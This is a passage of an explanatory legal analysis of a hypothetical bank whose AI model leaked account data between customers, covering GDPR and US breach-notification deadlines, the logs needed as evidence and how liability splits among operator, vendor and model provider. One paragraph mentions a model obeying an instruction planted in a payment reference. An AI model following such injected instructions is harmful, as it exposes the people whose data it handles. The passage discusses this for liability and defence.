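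The GDPR applies to a bank outside the EU if it offers its services to people there. It probably wouldn't apply just because some of Calder's US customers had moved to Europe. We assume Calder advertises accounts in all three countries, so the GDPR covers the 40.

The 72 hours start when the bank becomes aware of the breach. In its guidelines, the EU's board of data protection authorities takes this to mean a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data (EDPB, 2023). A single complaint may not provide that certainty, because a model can invent plausible details about a person who doesn't exist, but the bank has to investigate promptly. Here the 72 hours start at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, so the report is due by 10 a.m. on Friday.

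If Calder has no office in the EU, it has to report to the authorities in all three countries. Wiggin, a law firm, notes that the current guidelines require this even if the company has appointed a representative in one member state. A bank with its main EU office in Dublin could report to Ireland's authority alone, under the arrangement that One Nucleus, a life sciences association, describes for companies established in the EU.

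| Who | Must Calder tell them? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities in Ireland, France and Spain | Yes, unless a risk is unlikely | 10 a.m. on Friday |
| The 40 customers in the EU | Yes, if the risk is high | Without undue delay |
| Its US banking regulator | Probably not, for addresses and balances alone | As soon as possible if listed data leaked too |
| The 560 customers in the US | Probably not under federal guidance or most state laws | Depends on the state |
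| The FTC, if Calder were a non-bank lender | Yes, because the leak affects at least 500 people | 30 days after discovery |

Whether the risk is high depends largely on who received the data. If one attacker collected all 600 records, fraud is likely and Calder should tell the customers at once. If a cache fault showed each of 600 honest customers one stranger's details, the risk to each person is lower. The EDPB accepts that a trustworthy recipient can reduce the risk, but the bank would need a reason to trust the customers who saw the data.

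An extra field can also change what the law requires in the US. If the answers included full account numbers, the leak would fall under the banking agencies' definition, and Calder would have to contact its regulator and probably the 560.

Even without that field, telling only the 40 would make little sense, because a fraudster can call a customer in Ohio as easily as one in Dublin. Coinbase's letter is a useful model for the message. In it, the company explained which tricks to expect, listed things it would never ask for by phone, and told customers how to lock their accounts.

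If the other 560 customers lived in the UK instead, Calder would also report to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The UK kept the 72-hour rule when it left the EU.

### What the logs have to prove

The figure of 600 is only as good as the logs behind it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises operators to record who asked, which sources the assistant accessed and what it returned. For this leak, Calder would need to show:

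- whose records the software put into another customer's conversation
- which of them the server then sent out, in an answer or in the traffic behind it
- which account and device received each one
- where each affected customer lives
- when staff became reasonably certain of the breach
- when the repair took effect, and that no leak followed it

Suppose the retrieval logs show that 900 customers' records entered the wrong conversations, but the answers include records from only 600 of those customers. Calder can leave out the other 300 only if it kept the server's full responses, including any raw lookup results that customers didn't see on screen.

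Under the US banking guidance, a bank that can identify the affected customers precisely may notify only those for whom misuse is reasonably possible. If it lacks the logs to do that and knows only that someone opened a group of files, it should notify everyone in the group if misuse is reasonably possible. For an assistant that could reach every account, the group might be all of the bank's customers.

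Under the GDPR, the controller must be able to show that it followed the law, and the Council's draft keeps this duty. A bank that relied on the model provider's copies could lose the evidence if the provider deleted them before a customer complained. Calder's own logs can leak too, so Calder should record only an identifier where that is enough, and keep the full text in a separate store that few employees can open.

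### Operator, vendor and model provider

Suppose Calder bought its assistant from a chatbot vendor, which uses a model from another company. Calder decides what the assistant is for, so it is normally the controller. The vendor is its processor, and the model provider is usually a processor working for the vendor.

| What went wrong | Who failed to secure the data | Who reports to the authority |
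|---|---|---|
| Calder's own lookup tool accepts any customer number | Calder | Calder |
| The vendor's cache mixes up two customers | The vendor | Calder |
| An outsider gets into the provider's stored conversations | The provider | Calder |
| The provider uses the chats for its own purposes and leaks them | The provider, now a controller itself | The provider |

Article 33(2) of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The processor doesn't assess how serious the risk is first. The EDPB counts Calder as aware once the processor has told it, so a vendor's delay doesn't use up the bank's 72 hours, but it leaves customers exposed for longer. Calder's contracts should therefore set a deadline in hours for both companies and give the bank access to the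 logs it would need.

Article 25 of the GDPR currently requires data protection by design only from the controller, which often can't change how a vendor's product works. The Council's draft would extend this duty to processors for the services they offer, while leaving the controller responsible for deciding why and how to use the data. This would help a small shop that installs a ready-made chatbot and can't fix how it stores conversation histories.

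Under the GDPR, customers can claim compensation for their whole loss from any controller or processor responsible for part of it, so they don't have to work out which company failed before they claim. The companies then divide the cost between themselves. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions.

Liability is hardest to assign when a model obeys an instruction that someone planted in a payment reference. Some developers publish how often this happens, so a bank can hardly call it unforeseeable. The stronger argument is that the bank should have limited what the model could access. A provider would be more likely to be liable if it had promised a protection that it didn't supply. No published court decision appears to have settled who is liable.

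In 2023 guidance, the US federal banking agencies likewise wrote that using an outside supplier doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and follow the law. The FTC's rule also requires non-bank firms to choose suppliers that can protect customer data, and to check on them.

### What regulators have said and done

The ICO published a report on AI agents in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* calls it the first on the subject from any data protection regulator, and notes that it isn't formal guidance. The ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the ICO's view that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

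That rules out blaming the assistant, but it doesn't settle how companies share responsibility. According to techUK, a trade association, the ICO's report warns that it may be harder to tell controllers from processors when several companies supply parts of one agent.

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules. FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents working with sensitive data might store or disclose it unintentionally, but the warning created no new duty.

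As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a company because its assistant disclosed one customer's data to another. The nearest precedent is the €15 million fine against OpenAI that Italy's data protection authority announced in December 2024, partly because the company hadn't reported ChatGPT's March 2023 leak to the authority. The fine also covered other matters, including the use of personal data for training, and OpenAI said it would appeal.
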